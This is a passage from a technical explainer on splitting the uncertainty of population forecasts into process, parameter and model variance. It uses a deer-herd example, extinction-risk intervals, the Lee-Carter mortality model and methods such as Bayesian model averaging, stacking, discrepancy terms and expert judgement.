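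3. Record the mean and variance of the 100 final log stocks.
4. Return to step 1 and repeat 2,000 times.
5. Average the 2,000 variances to get the process variance, and take the variance of the 2,000 means to get the parameter variance.

Step 5 applies the law of total variance, treating each set of 100 trajectories as a group. If the sets are small, chance variation in their means makes the estimated parameter variance too high. A single trajectory per parameter draw is enough to estimate only the total variance.

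After 20 years, the median is about 2,330 animals in a set with a drawn value of 0.042, one standard error above the estimate, and about 950 in a set with a drawn value of −0.002, one standard error below it. Within each set, the trajectories differ only because of their yearly shocks.

A common mistake is to redraw the mean growth every year inside the inner loop. If the true mean is −0.002, it is −0.002 every year, so a projection based on a higher estimate is too high by a growing amount. Redrawing turns this lasting error into an extra yearly shock, which later draws partly cancel. The yearly variance rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0105, which adds 0.025 to the variance of the log stock over 50 years. The correct addition is 1.25.

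McGowan, Runge and Larson (2011), in *Incorporating parametric uncertainty into population viability analysis models*, describe the correct arrangement for wildlife, with parameter uncertainty in the loop over replicate simulations and year-to-year variation in the loop over time steps. In their example of the piping plover, a threatened shorebird of the United States and Canada, the final population was very low with or without parameter uncertainty, but the estimated extinction risk was much greater with it. They point out that standard analyses often leave this uncertainty out, and that including it could change a decision on whether to list a species as threatened.

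The shocks in the inner loop should contain only process variance. If an analyst leaves sampling variance in the yearly shocks to survival and also draws average survival from its sampling distribution, sampling error enters the projection twice.

### How the parameter share grows with the horizon

The log of the example stock follows a random walk with drift, changing each year by a constant (the drift) plus an independent shock. For this model, simple algebra gives the same answer as the simulation.

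The analyst estimates the drift μ as the average of T yearly changes in the log stock. The intermediate values cancel in that average, so the estimate is (last log stock − first log stock)/T. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, stress how little of the data this uses. The variance of the estimate is s²/T.

After h years, the log stock is

x(h) = x(0) + hμ + (sum of h shocks)

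If μ is fixed, only the shocks vary. They are independent, so their variances add:

Process variance = h s²

An error in μ enters the projection h times over, because it repeats every year. Multiplying a quantity by h multiplies its variance by h²:

Parameter variance = h² × s²/T

The parameter share of the total is therefore

(h² s²/T) / (h s² + h² s²/T) = h/(h + T)

The two variances are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. The yearly variance s² cancels, so the share is the same for a volatile insect population and a stable whale population with equally long records. Runs of good and bad years don't change the share much either, because they raise both parts by about the same factor.

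This table applies the formulas to the example stock, with variances on the log scale and ranges in animals.

| Horizon (years) | Process variance | Parameter variance | Parameter share | 80% range, process only | 80% range, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 33% | 810–1,830 | 740–2,010 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 840–2,650 | 660–3,360 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 71% | 1,100–6,730 | 500–14,800 |

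A 50-year projection that leaves out parameter uncertainty shows the stock almost certainly growing. Including it gives a range from half to almost 15 times the present stock. Parameter uncertainty can also make a large contribution in other models. Gauthier, Péron and colleagues (2016), in *Partitioning prediction uncertainty in climate-dependent population models*, found that sampling variance dominated their projections for a goose population.

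Only a longer record reduces the parameter variance. Counting the herd every month for 20 years would give a much better estimate of s, but the estimate of the drift would still depend only on the first and last counts. With an 80-year record, the parameter share at a 50-year horizon would fall from 71% to 38%.

Since the drift depends on those two counts, an error in the last one affects both the starting stock and the drift. If the last count is 5% too high, the projection starts 5% too high and the drift is too high by 0.05/20, or 0.0025 a year. After 50 years, the two errors together put the log stock about 0.17 too high. An analyst who draws the starting stock and the drift independently misses this link. The effect is small compared with the example stock's total standard deviation of 1.32, but it would matter more for a steadier population with poor counts.

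The formulas also assume that the drift stays constant through the record and the whole horizon. If mean growth varies over the decades, the record predicts future growth less well than s²/T implies. According to Hakoyama, Halley argued in 2003 that this variation makes extinction forecasts less sensitive to the estimated growth rate, and so more precise, while Ellner replied that it also makes the parameters harder to estimate.

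### The chance of falling below 100 animals

Parameter uncertainty matters most for rare outcomes. For the example stock to be below 100 animals in year 50, its log must fall by 2.30 when the projection has it rising by 1.00, which puts the outcome 3.30 below its expected value. With process variance alone, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the outcome is 4.67 standard deviations below the expected value and its probability is about 1.5 in a million. Adding parameter uncertainty raises the standard deviation to 1.32, so the distance is 2.50 standard deviations and the probability is about 0.6%, roughly 4,000 times higher. The mistaken simulation that redraws the mean each year would give 2.6 in a million.

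Almost all of the extra risk comes from the possibility that the herd is really declining. If the true mean growth is one standard error below the estimate, the chance of being below 100 in year 50 is 0.1%. At two standard errors below, which is a decline of about 2.5% a year, the chance is 7%, and at three it is 53%. Growth rates that low are improbable, but they raise the risk so much that they account for most of the average risk. Among simulated herds that end below 100, the true mean growth averages a decline of about 3.3% a year.

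Uncertainty about the yearly standard deviation also adds to the risk. It widens the 80% range by only about 4% on the log scale, but it thickens the tails of the distribution. In a Bayesian calculation with vague priors, it raises the probability that the population is below 100 in year 50 from 0.6% to about 1.1%. A modeller who checks only the middle of the distribution could reasonably ignore this uncertainty and underestimate that risk by a factor of nearly two.

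Conservation assessments usually estimate the probability that a population will fall below the threshold at any time, even if it recovers before the final year. This probability is at least as high as the probability of being below the threshold in the final year. For the example stock, it is about 0.0005% with process variance alone and 0.8% with both process variance and parameter uncertainty. A report should specify which of the two probabilities it gives.

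### How precise an extinction estimate can be

Averaging over the possible drifts gives a single probability. Much of the literature on extinction risk instead calculates the probability from the best estimates and puts a confidence interval around it. Dennis, Munholland and Scott (1991), in *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species*, made this practical for species known only from a series of counts. They treated the log of the population as a random walk with drift, estimated the drift and variance from the counts, and derived extinction probabilities from these. They emphasized that, by chance, a species with negative average growth can prosper for a while and one with positive average growth can become endangered.

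Researchers soon questioned the precision of such estimates. Ludwig asked in the title of a 1999 paper whether it is meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction. By Hakoyama's account, he found that intervals become very wide when analysts fit models to short series, and he warned that ignoring the intervals encourages over-optimism. Fieberg and Ellner concluded in 2000 that estimates are reliable only for horizons of about 10–20% of the record's length. By that rule, forecasting extinction over a century would require 500 to 1,000 years of counts.

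The reason is the same ratio as before. The extinction probability depends mainly on the number of standard deviations between the expected log stock and the threshold. An error of s/√T in the drift moves the expected stock by h s/√T, and dividing this by the process standard deviation, s√h, gives √(h/T). With P for the estimated probability and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, an approximate 95% interval runs from

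Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − 1.96√(h/T)) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + 1.96√(h/T))

When the estimated risk is 50%, a 20-year record and a 50-year horizon give an interval of 0.1% to 99.9%, so the data provide almost no information about the risk. Even when the horizon is a fifth as long as the record, which is within Fieberg and Ellner's limit, the interval is 19% to 81%.

Risk estimates close to 0% or 100% can be much more precise. Holmes and colleagues (2007) found many narrow intervals in a set of over 100 vertebrate populations, each with 20 years of counts. This seemed to contradict the theory, but Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, showed that the theory holds for these populations too. When the estimated risk was between 25% and 75%, the intervals still covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. But the populations had a median yearly standard deviation of only 0.08, compared with the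 0.3 to 0.7 typical of the studies that had found the worst problems. With less yearly variation, fewer combinations of horizon and threshold give an intermediate risk.

The example stock illustrates both situations. Its estimated risk of falling below 100 animals within 50 years has a 95% interval from practically zero to 8%, which is precise enough to rule out a high risk if the model is right. With the same data and time horizon, the estimated risk of falling below 500 animals is 5%, but its interval runs from 0.01% to 86%.

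These intervals treat the yearly standard deviation as exactly known, which can be a serious fault. Hakoyama simulated 2,688 combinations of growth, variance, horizon, threshold and record length, with 10,000 replicates of each. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty only in the drift missed the true probability 27% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. A common bootstrap interval missed it 9% of the time, and Hakoyama's own method, which uses the exact sampling distributions of both estimates, missed it 5.3% of the time.

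Hakoyama also used this method to calculate how many years of data are needed to show that extinction risk over a century is below 10%. If the true risk is very small, 10 to 20 years is enough. Fieberg and Ellner's rule requires a record five to ten times as long as the horizon because it is for estimating any risk accurately, not just ruling out a high one. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the Japanese eel as Endangered because of its decline, but Hakoyama's two harvest series gave extinction probabilities far below the Union's thresholds, with narrow intervals.

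Such narrow intervals are only as reliable as the model used to calculate them. Ellner and Holmes point out that a calculation based on yearly environmental variation leaves out catastrophes, inbreeding, habitat loss and new predators. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses species at risk in Canada, notes that the random-walk approximation works for many age-structured populations but performs poorly when a population is small and highly variable, or when crowding strongly limits its growth. The eel result therefore rules out extinction through continued decline and ordinary fluctuations, but not through a sudden failure of recruitment.

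### The drift in the Lee-Carter mortality model

Demographers face the same problem when they forecast mortality. The Lee-Carter model describes the log of the death rate at each age as an average level for that age plus an age-specific sensitivity multiplied by an index k, which is the same for all ages. Only k has to be forecast, and Lee and Carter modelled it as a random walk with drift. *Thirty years on* (Basellini, Camarda and Booth, 2023) describes the trend in k as almost invariably linear.

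For the United States, Lee and Carter used a series from 1900 to 1989 to estimate that the mortality index k had a drift of −0.365 a year and a yearly standard deviation of 0.652. The series contains 89 yearly changes, so the standard error of the drift is 0.652/√89, or about 0.069. The drift is more than five times its standard error, so there is little doubt that mortality was falling, but uncertainty about the pace still matters over a long horizon. By 2050, 61 years ahead, the yearly shocks alone give k a standard deviation of 5.1, and the uncertain drift alone gives 4.2. Parameter uncertainty therefore accounts for 61/(61 + 89), or 41%, of the variance.

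The usual Lee-Carter intervals leave out parameter uncertainty. Girosi and King note that the standard errors grow with the square root of the horizon and would be larger if they included estimation uncertainty. *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a set of university course notes, reproduces the forecast and puts life expectancy in 2050 at 84.3 years, with a 95% interval from 80.7 to 87.7. Adding the drift's uncertainty widens the spread of k, the model's mortality index, by 30%. If life expectancy responds roughly in proportion, the interval becomes about 79.6 to 88.7.

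The length of the record also mattered here. Lee and Carter had death rates by age only for 1933 to 1987, and they estimated k for the other years from less detailed data. Using only those years would have left 54 changes instead of 89. With the same yearly variation, the drift's standard error would have been 0.089 and its share in 2050 53%.

Alho suspected that the published intervals were too narrow. He noticed that the forecasts are essentially straight lines through the first and last observations, and he laid a transparent ruler over the graph to see how the line would move if the record started or ended in other years. He also objected to the treatment of the 1918 influenza epidemic. Lee and Carter had given that year its own term in the equation, so it did not count towards the yearly variation. Including it would have made the interval for k in 2065 57% wider. That one year out of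 89 therefore affects the width more than the drift's uncertainty, which widens the interval by 36%. Both parts of the variance depend on s, so deciding which years count as ordinary affects them equally.

### Why mean-reverting models behave differently

Parameter variance grows with the square of the horizon because an error in the drift accumulates every year without correction. In many populations, however, constraints such as limited food or territory pull numbers back toward a long-run level. In a mean-reverting model, only a fraction φ of the log stock's deviation from that level carries over each year, and a new shock is then added.

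With φ = 0.7 and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.10, a shock loses half its effect after two years and nearly all of it after ten, so the process variance stops growing at s²/(1 − φ²), or about 0.020. The main uncertain parameter is now the long-run level. If a 20-year record overestimates it by 7%, the projection is 7% too high in both year 10 and year 50, because the level enters the projection once rather than h times. The parameter share stays at about 20% at every long horizon. If the level is near 1,000 animals, the 80% range in year 50 is about 820 to 1,220, compared with 500 to 14,800 for the random walk.

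An estimated trend can make parameter uncertainty dominate a long projection even when process variance doesn't grow. Suppose the example stock returns to a straight trend line after every shock, and its 21 counts scatter independently around the line with a standard deviation of 0.10. Process variance then stays at 0.01, but the effect of estimation error in the slope grows with the horizon. After 50 years, that error contributes a variance of about 0.047, over 80% of the total. The total is still only a thirtieth of the total under the random walk model, because all 21 counts help to determine the slope.

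Lee and Carter found a similar narrowing when they projected the death rate at ages 30–34 with a regression on time. Their own model gave a 95% range of 0.00009 to 0.00036 for 2065, while the regression gave 0.00016 to 0.00031, about half as wide. Neither range included parameter uncertainty.

A narrow range is a good reason to choose a mean-reverting model only if the population really does revert, and short records tend to suggest reversion even when there is none. When analysts fit φ to 20 years of data from a random walk without drift, they get about 0.75 on average, although the true value is 1. The population appears to return to a level because any short stretch of a random walk stays fairly close to its own average. An analyst who accepts an estimate of 0.75 will report a small, constant parameter variance for a population whose uncertainty grows every year.

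Hakoyama recommends density-dependent models for populations near equilibrium and the random walk for those that are growing or declining. Ginzburg et al. (1990) compared extinction risks under different assumptions about density dependence and found that the choice has large consequences for conservation. Drawing parameters, however carefully, cannot reveal a wrong choice of model, because every draw uses the same equations.

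## Measuring the effect of the choice of model

In the random-walk simulations of the example stock, no draw produces a herd that stops growing because its range is full. But with a mean log growth of 0.02 a year, the herd grew from about 670 animals to 1,000 over 20 years, so it may still be growing or may have just reached the number its land can feed.

These possibilities lead to very different projections. After 50 years, the 80% range is 500 to 14,800 animals under the random walk with drift but 820 to 1,220 under the mean-reverting model with a level near 1,000.

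An analyst can check a model by looking at its residuals, the differences between observed and fitted growth rates. Residuals can reveal errors within the range of the data, but not how the herd would behave at 2,000 animals if it has never been that large. A mean-reverting model can also fit well and still be wrong, because 20 years of data from a random walk often look mean-reverting. Evidence of the errors that residuals miss has to come from other models, an added error term, experts or the record of past forecasts.

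### Several models with equal weights

An analyst can fit several models, project the stock with each, and treat the model as the group in the law of total variance. The variance of the models' mean projections is the between-model variance. For two models with weights w and 1 − w, whose means are d apart, it is

w(1 − w)d²

In year 50, the mean log stocks of the example's two models are 1.00 apart, so with equal weights the between-model variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.00² = 0.25. The average within-model variance is (1.75 + 0.02)/2, or about 0.89, which brings the total to 1.14, less than the 1.75 of the random walk alone. Adding a second model to allow for model uncertainty can therefore narrow the range. Here it narrows to about 750 to 8,300 animals because the added model has so little variance of its own.

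Using equal weights assumes that all the models are equally plausible and that together they cover the possibilities. The result therefore depends on which models are included, even when the herd and the data stay the same. Entering the random walk twice, in two nearly identical versions, lowers the between-model variance to 0.22. Keeping the original two models and adding a third, in which disease makes the herd shrink by 2% a year, raises it to 0.67.

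Real sets of models can disagree just as strongly. In *Probabilistic World Population Projections Based on Expert Opinion*, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (1996) compared nine projections of the US population around 2065, all made around 1990, whose means ranged from 296 to 680 million. A time-series model of the log of the population had a 95% interval of 551 to 836 million, while the Census Bureau's was 207 to 456 million. These intervals do not overlap, so anyone who saw only one would have had no hint of the other. An analyst can make the same comparison between institutions that project world population, or between alternative assumptions about how a tropical forest grows.

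### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging uses the data to set the weights. With y for the data and M_k for the k-th model, the posterior probability of the model is

P(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) P(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) P(M_j)

P(M_k) is the probability the analyst gives the model before seeing the data, often the same for every model. The other factor, p(y | M_k), is the marginal likelihood:

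p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_k) p(θ | M_k) dθ

To score a model, the analyst calculates the probability of the observed data at each value of the parameters θ and averages these probabilities, weighting each by the prior probability of that value. A model scores well only if much of its prior lies on values that fit the data. A flexible model that fits very well at one setting and badly at most others can score lower than a simple one. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecast distributions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

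Because the marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, it depends heavily on how wide the prior is. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is already almost flat over that range, so widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

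The example stock shows how this affects a projection. Suppose one model fixes the drift at zero, and the other estimates it with a normal prior centred on zero. Each model has a prior probability of one half and a known yearly standard deviation of 0.10. Only the width of the prior on the drift varies in the table.

| Prior standard deviation of the drift | Estimated drift and its standard deviation | Weight on the model with drift | Between-model variance of the log stock in year 50 |
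|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.017 ± 0.020 | 36% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 ± 0.022 | 6% | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.020 ± 0.022 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

In the last two rows, the estimate and the projection from the model with drift are practically the same, but the weight on that model falls by a factor of nine. Under a prior standard deviation of 0.5, growth of 65% a year is unremarkable, even though deer herds don't plausibly grow that fast. Such priors are common because they are harmless when an analyst fits a single model, but in model averaging they can make model uncertainty seem to disappear. A prior based on similar herds, with a standard deviation of 0.02, gives the model with drift a weight of 47%.

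### Twenty-seven models of England and Wales

In *Integrating uncertainty in time series population forecasts* (2013), Abel, Bijak and colleagues applied model averaging to the population of England and Wales, which grew from 15.8 million in 1841 to 53.9 million in 2007. They modelled the year-to-year change in the growth rate, without including age, births, deaths or migration.

Their 27 models come from three families of nine. In every family, one model treats the yearly changes as independent, and the other eight let each change depend on the previous one to eight changes. The families differ in how they treat the size of the random shocks:

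- With constant variance, the shocks have the same typical size throughout.
- With stochastic volatility, the typical size changes a little every year and tends to return to a long-run average.
- With random variance shifts, it stays fixed for long periods and occasionally jumps. The estimated chance of a jump was about 4% a year.

The shocks were largest during the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic and much smaller in recent decades.

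Abel and colleagues gave each of the 27 models the same prior probability and used weak priors for the parameters. The stochastic-volatility model with independent changes had a posterior probability of 0.828, and the one in which each change depends on the previous year's had 0.126. Other stochastic-volatility models shared the remaining 5%, and both other families had probabilities close to zero. The averaged forecast for 2032 has a median of 62.9 million and an 80% interval of 55.2 to 71.6 million. Its 60% interval is 9.0 million wide, which is 55% of the width of the 80% interval. The ratio for a normal distribution is 66%, so the forecast has longer tails.

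They then repeated the averaging without the stochastic-volatility family. Two variance-shift models took almost all the weight, 0.558 and 0.440. The median barely moved, but the interval became much narrower. For example, with the simplest model in each family, the 80% range for the growth rate in 2032 is 2.3 percentage points wide with stochastic volatility and 1.0 with variance shifts. The stochastic-volatility model uses the whole record, including wars, to estimate how much volatility can change. The variance-shift model mostly carries forward the latest level of volatility, which was a historic low.

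The paper combines model and parameter uncertainty in a single forecast distribution and does not report how much each contributes. An analyst could calculate the contributions by recording which model produced each simulated trajectory. For these models, however, the between-model variance would be close to zero, because one model has most of the weight and the medians are nearly equal. If the two distributions of the 2032 growth rate have similar shapes, the variance under the stochastic-volatility model is about five times that under the variance-shift model. The between-model variance would not reflect this difference, because it measures only how far apart the models' means are. Anyone who reports it should also report how much the within-model variances differ.

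### Hindcasts and the latest population estimate

Abel and colleagues also tested their method on past data. They ended the record at 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975, recalculated the weights each time and forecast the next 25 years. The table lists the total weight for each family.

| Last year of data | Stochastic volatility | Variance shifts | Constant variance | Forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
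| 1900 | 35% | 51% | 14% | Too narrow; several later growth rates fell in the tails |
| 1925 | 91% | 9% | 0% | Much wider, after a war and a pandemic |
| 1950 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Also wide; growth fell sharply at once but stayed inside the 5th percentile |
| 1975 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Too wide; growth stayed between the 30th and 70th percentiles |

Averaging over 27 models could not make the 1900 forecast allow for the First World War, because nothing in the record up to then resembled it. The 1975 forecast had the opposite problem, allowing for a return of wartime volatility that never came. Growth rates in neighbouring years are closely related, so 25 years of them provide far fewer than 25 independent tests. Even so, the variance-shift models, which had almost no weight in 1975, appeared better calibrated to the following years than the averaged forecast. A model's weight measures how well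 it explains the whole record, which can differ from how well it will forecast the next 25 years.

The population of England and Wales reached 62.0 million in mid-2025, according to *Population estimates for England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, ONS, 2026). That is about 1.8 million more than if the population had grown steadily to the 2007 forecast's median for 2032, which would have given about 60.2 million in 2025. But growth has slowed, from 1.4% in the year to mid-2023 to 0.4% in the year to mid-2025, mostly because net migration fell. The latest ONS projections are 62.7 million for 2029 and 63.5 million for 2034, which implies about 63.2 million in 2032.

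The median therefore looks likely to be close. This is good evidence for the central forecast but weak evidence about its uncertainty, because a much narrower interval would also have contained 63.2 million.

### When every model shares an assumption

The medians of the 27 models agree mainly because of how the models are built, rather than because the evidence is strong. Each model describes changes in the growth rate, and none includes a term that would pull growth back towards a normal level, so each projects a median growth rate close to the latest one. Growth averaged 0.74% a year between 1841 and 2007, and a model that returned to this average at once would put the population in 2032 at about 64.8 million. A model that included ages and migration could give a different figure again.

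The spread among models' projections reflects only the errors that the models do not share. Suppose the errors of ten models each consist of a shared part with variance 0.09 and an individual part with variance 0.01. The variance among their projections will then be about 0.01, and averaging the projections will reduce the error variance only from 0.10 to 0.091. An analyst who used the spread to measure model uncertainty would understate it roughly tenfold.

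Yao and colleagues prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that contains the rival models as special cases. For the example herd, this could be a model that estimates how strongly the population is pulled back towards a level. With no pull, the model is a random walk. The choice between models becomes a parameter, and the analyst can consider every strength of pull instead of only two. Yao and colleagues concede that such models take more thought and computing. A larger model also still covers only the mechanisms its builders thought to include.

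### Stacking on predictive performance

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, then as data accumulate the weights still converge on the single model whose predictions are closest to the truth.

Yao and colleagues give an example with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The candidate models are eight normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means of 1, 2, ..., 8. The candidate with mean 3 is closest. Each observation multiplies the odds in its favour over the candidate with mean 4 by about 1.1 on average, so after 50 observations the odds are typically about 150 to 1. The analyst is then nearly certain of a model that is wrong, and the between-model variance is close to zero.

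Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability density that the model gives to the missing value. After doing this for every observation, she chooses the weights w_k, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, to maximise

(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k)

where y_−i means all the data except observation i. In the example, the best weights are roughly 60% on the candidate with mean 3 and 40% on the one with mean 4, and they stay there however much data arrive.

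Stacking also handles duplicate models better than model averaging does. As Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate with mean 4, model averaging gave it more weight and predicted worse, while the stacked forecast did not change. Dilution priors, which Edward George proposed in 2010, address this problem in model averaging by giving less prior weight to models that closely resemble each other. The analyst then has to decide how similar two models are, which is easy for exact copies but harder for two theories of fertility.

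Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that stacking can only produce mixtures of the listed models, and a mixture cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. In the example, no weighting of the eight candidates gives exactly the true distribution, because any mixture is wider than each of its components. Stacking is also unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found their approximation poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, so 20 growth rates would support a model with at most four parameters. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that leave-one-out testing is optimal in the Bayesian sense under some conditions, but only in the limit of large samples.

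Leaving out one growth rate tests only a one-year forecast, so it is a weak test of models used for long projections. With the herd at 1,000 animals, the random walk predicts log growth of 0.02 next year and the mean-reverting model predicts zero. The difference is a fifth of the yearly standard deviation, so one more year of data hardly distinguishes the models, but by year 50 their median projections are 2,720 and 1,000 animals. An analyst with a long enough record can instead score each model on forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead, though she will have few independent cases.

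### An explicit discrepancy term

Another option is to keep one model and add a term for its error. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed this for complex simulations, and illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In simplified form,

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + random error

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the place or the year, θ for the unknown parameters, and δ for the discrepancy, which is the difference between the model and reality that remains even with the best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The analyst specifies the typical size of δ and how quickly its values at two points become unrelated as the points move apart. The analyst then uses the data to estimate where the model tends to be too high or too low,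 and corrects the forecast accordingly.

The record alone cannot separate parameters from discrepancy, because different combinations of the two can explain the same data. Suppose the model is a straight trend in the log of the example stock, which rose by 0.4 in 20 years. The drift may be 0.02 with no discrepancy, or 0.01 with a discrepancy that grew slowly from 0 to 0.2. In the first case, the stock in year 50 of the projection is about 2,720. In the second, if the discrepancy fades away again, it is about 1,350.

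According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that the method gives biased parameter estimates when a model is systematically wrong, unless the analyst knows the form of the discrepancy beforehand. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) adds that the prior on the discrepancy can influence these estimates no matter how much data the analyst collects.

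Defenders reply that the method's main use is prediction. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) accepts that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but finds its predictions more robust, and the 2026 review reports that many still consider it the gold standard for predictions within the range of the data. Statisticians have also reduced the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) uses a discrepancy that is orthogonal to the model, which roughly means that δ cannot imitate the effect of changing a parameter. In the example, the trend would then explain as much of the rise as it could, leaving only the curvature to δ.

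A projection, however, always extends beyond the data. Suppose the discrepancy δ in the log stock has a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and values a few decades apart are unrelated. Fifty years ahead, the data no longer inform δ, so it adds its prior variance of 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it would add 0.16. The term is still useful, since leaving it out assumes that the discrepancy is exactly zero, but at long horizons the analyst's choice of prior determines its contribution.

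### Expert judgement

Some forecasters ask experts how far the future may depart from the central projection, as Lutz and colleagues did for the first probabilistic projections of world population. For each of 13 regions, experts gave low, central and high values for fertility, mortality and migration. Lutz and colleagues assumed that the range from low to high covered 90% of possible outcomes, fitted a normal distribution to it, and ran 4,000 simulations. The 95% interval for world population in 2100 ran from 5.7 to 17.3 billion.

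Their argument for using experts was that every projection rests on judgement anyway. A time-series model turns assumptions about stationarity or the form of a variable into a population figure in a way that few users can follow. It mostly uses short-run information, relating each variable to its values in the last few years. An expert can take into account a change in policy or a theory of why fertility falls. Expert judgement also works in countries with little past data.

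*Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* (Billari, Graziani and Melilli, 2012) reports that experts widely underestimate uncertainty, particularly after a period of stable trends, and that US experts repeatedly forecast smaller declines in mortality than occurred. Based on the size of historical errors, the paper's forecast for Italy treats a low-to-high range as covering only about 50% of outcomes. If the same range covers 50% of outcomes instead of 90%, the standard deviation is 2.4 times as large and the variance about six times as large.

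In the 1996 projections, one random draw fixed a region's whole fertility path to 2100, so a region that started high stayed high. Billari and colleagues changed the questions put to experts so that the answers imply how strongly deviations persist, which experts find hard to state as a correlation. They ask for a central and a high value at the midpoint of the forecast, then for the central value at the end if the midpoint turns out high.

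Critics object that attaching probabilities to such judgements gives a false sense of precision. Supporters reply that they only make explicit the assumptions that other projections leave implicit, and that their results hardly depend on the exact shape of the assumed distributions (Lutz and KC, 2010, *Dimensions of global population projections*). That is a fair defence of the distributions' shape but not of their width, which overconfidence makes too narrow.

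Experts' central assumptions also move with recent events. The UK's 2022-based official projections assumed long-term net migration of 340,000 a year. The 2024-based projections, which were prepared after a steep fall in migration and drew partly on expert advice, assume 230,000. Between the two rounds, published 15 months apart, the projected UK population in 2034 fell from 72.2 to 71.0 million.

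An expert's range for future fertility, such as 1.4 to 2.0 children per woman, covers every source of uncertainty at once, so it does not show how much comes from poor data, doubts about theory or chance. Asking the expert for a separate range under each of several theories would help to show how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model.

### Past forecast errors

Forecasters can also measure how wrong earlier projections were and assume new ones will be about as wrong. Nathan Keyfitz and Michael Stoto proposed this in the early 1980s. In a more detailed version, the scaled model of error, the forecaster adds random shocks to the logs of future birth and death rates, with sizes and correlations taken from past errors. The Uncertain Population of Europe project used this method for its national forecasts.

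The errors of past projections include mistakes that all forecasters of a period shared, which a comparison of their models would miss. If every model in 1960 had assumed that high fertility would last, the comparison would have shown agreement despite large errors.

The method assumes that today's forecasters make mistakes of the same size as their predecessors. Lutz and colleagues also object that it gives odd results when current projections disagree. If past errors averaged 15%, and one projection gives 10 million people and another 20 million, the method gives two ranges, 8.5 to 11.5 million and 17 to 23 million, with nothing in between. At least one of the projections must be wrong by far more than 15%, so past errors understate the uncertainty in this case.

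Past projections provide few errors at long horizons, because measuring the error at 50 years requires a projection that is at least 50 years old. Projections from neighbouring years also tend to miss the same turning point, so 20 projections that all miss one fall in fertility provide little more information about error than a single projection would.

An analyst can roughly estimate model error by subtracting the process and parameter variance from the total variance of past forecast errors. For the example stock, the random walk implies that process and parameters together contribute a variance of 0.15 in the log stock after ten years. If the errors in past ten-year forecasts of similar herds had a variance of 0.20, the remaining 0.05 would be a rough measure of model error plus any error in the starting count. With only ten independent past errors, the 0.20 has a standard error of about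 0.09, so the remainder could easily be zero or 0.15.

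## Dividing the total variance among the sources

An analyst first has to choose the quantity whose variance she will divide, such as a herd's growth in one year or its size fifty years from now. Process, parameter and model uncertainty contribute to these two variances in different proportions.

### Choosing the quantity

If the random walk is the right model of the example stock, growth in any single future year has a variance of 0.01 from that year's shock and 0.0005 from the error in the estimated drift. Parameter uncertainty therefore contributes about 5% of the total variance. For growth accumulated over the next 50 years, parameter uncertainty contributes 71%, because the error in the drift repeats every year.

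The scale matters too. Let a be the parameter variance and p the process variance of the log stock, and let M be the mean stock in animals. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the variance of the number of animals divides into

Parameter variance = M²(e^a − 1)

Process variance = M² e^a (e^p − 1)

At 50 years, a is 1.25 and p is 0.50, so the parameter part is 2.49M² and the process part is 2.26M². The parameter share is 52%, compared with 71% on the log scale. Shocks contribute a larger share on the population scale because their effect is proportional to herd size. A good year that adds 10% brings 100 animals to a herd of 1,000 and 1,000 animals to a herd of 10,000, and herds that large are most likely when the drift is high.

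For a national population the two scales give nearly the same answer. If the log of the population in 2050 has a standard deviation of 0.05, the shares differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For a volatile stock over a long horizon, the choice of scale should depend on the purpose. A manager who buys feed for each animal needs the variance in the number of animals. Logs suit questions about proportional change, such as whether the herd will halve. The calculations below use logs except where they are in numbers of animals.

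The division of variance also affects forecasts for known and new sites differently. Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, compares two imaginary studies that each follow ten sites for ten years and find the same total variance. In one, 75% of the variance lies between sites, and in the other, 75% lies between years. Next year at a known site is easier to predict in the first study, because the site's own history shows how it differs from the others. A new site in the current year is easier to predict in the second.

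The main source of uncertainty can differ between outputs of the same model, even at one site. Akash B V (2026), in *Variance Decomposition*, analysed a model of carbon and water at 17 cropland sites in California. Weather tended to drive uncertainty in fast processes such as plant growth, while uncertainty in soil carbon, which changes slowly, came mainly from not knowing how much carbon the soil held at the start.

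### The three-level law of total variance

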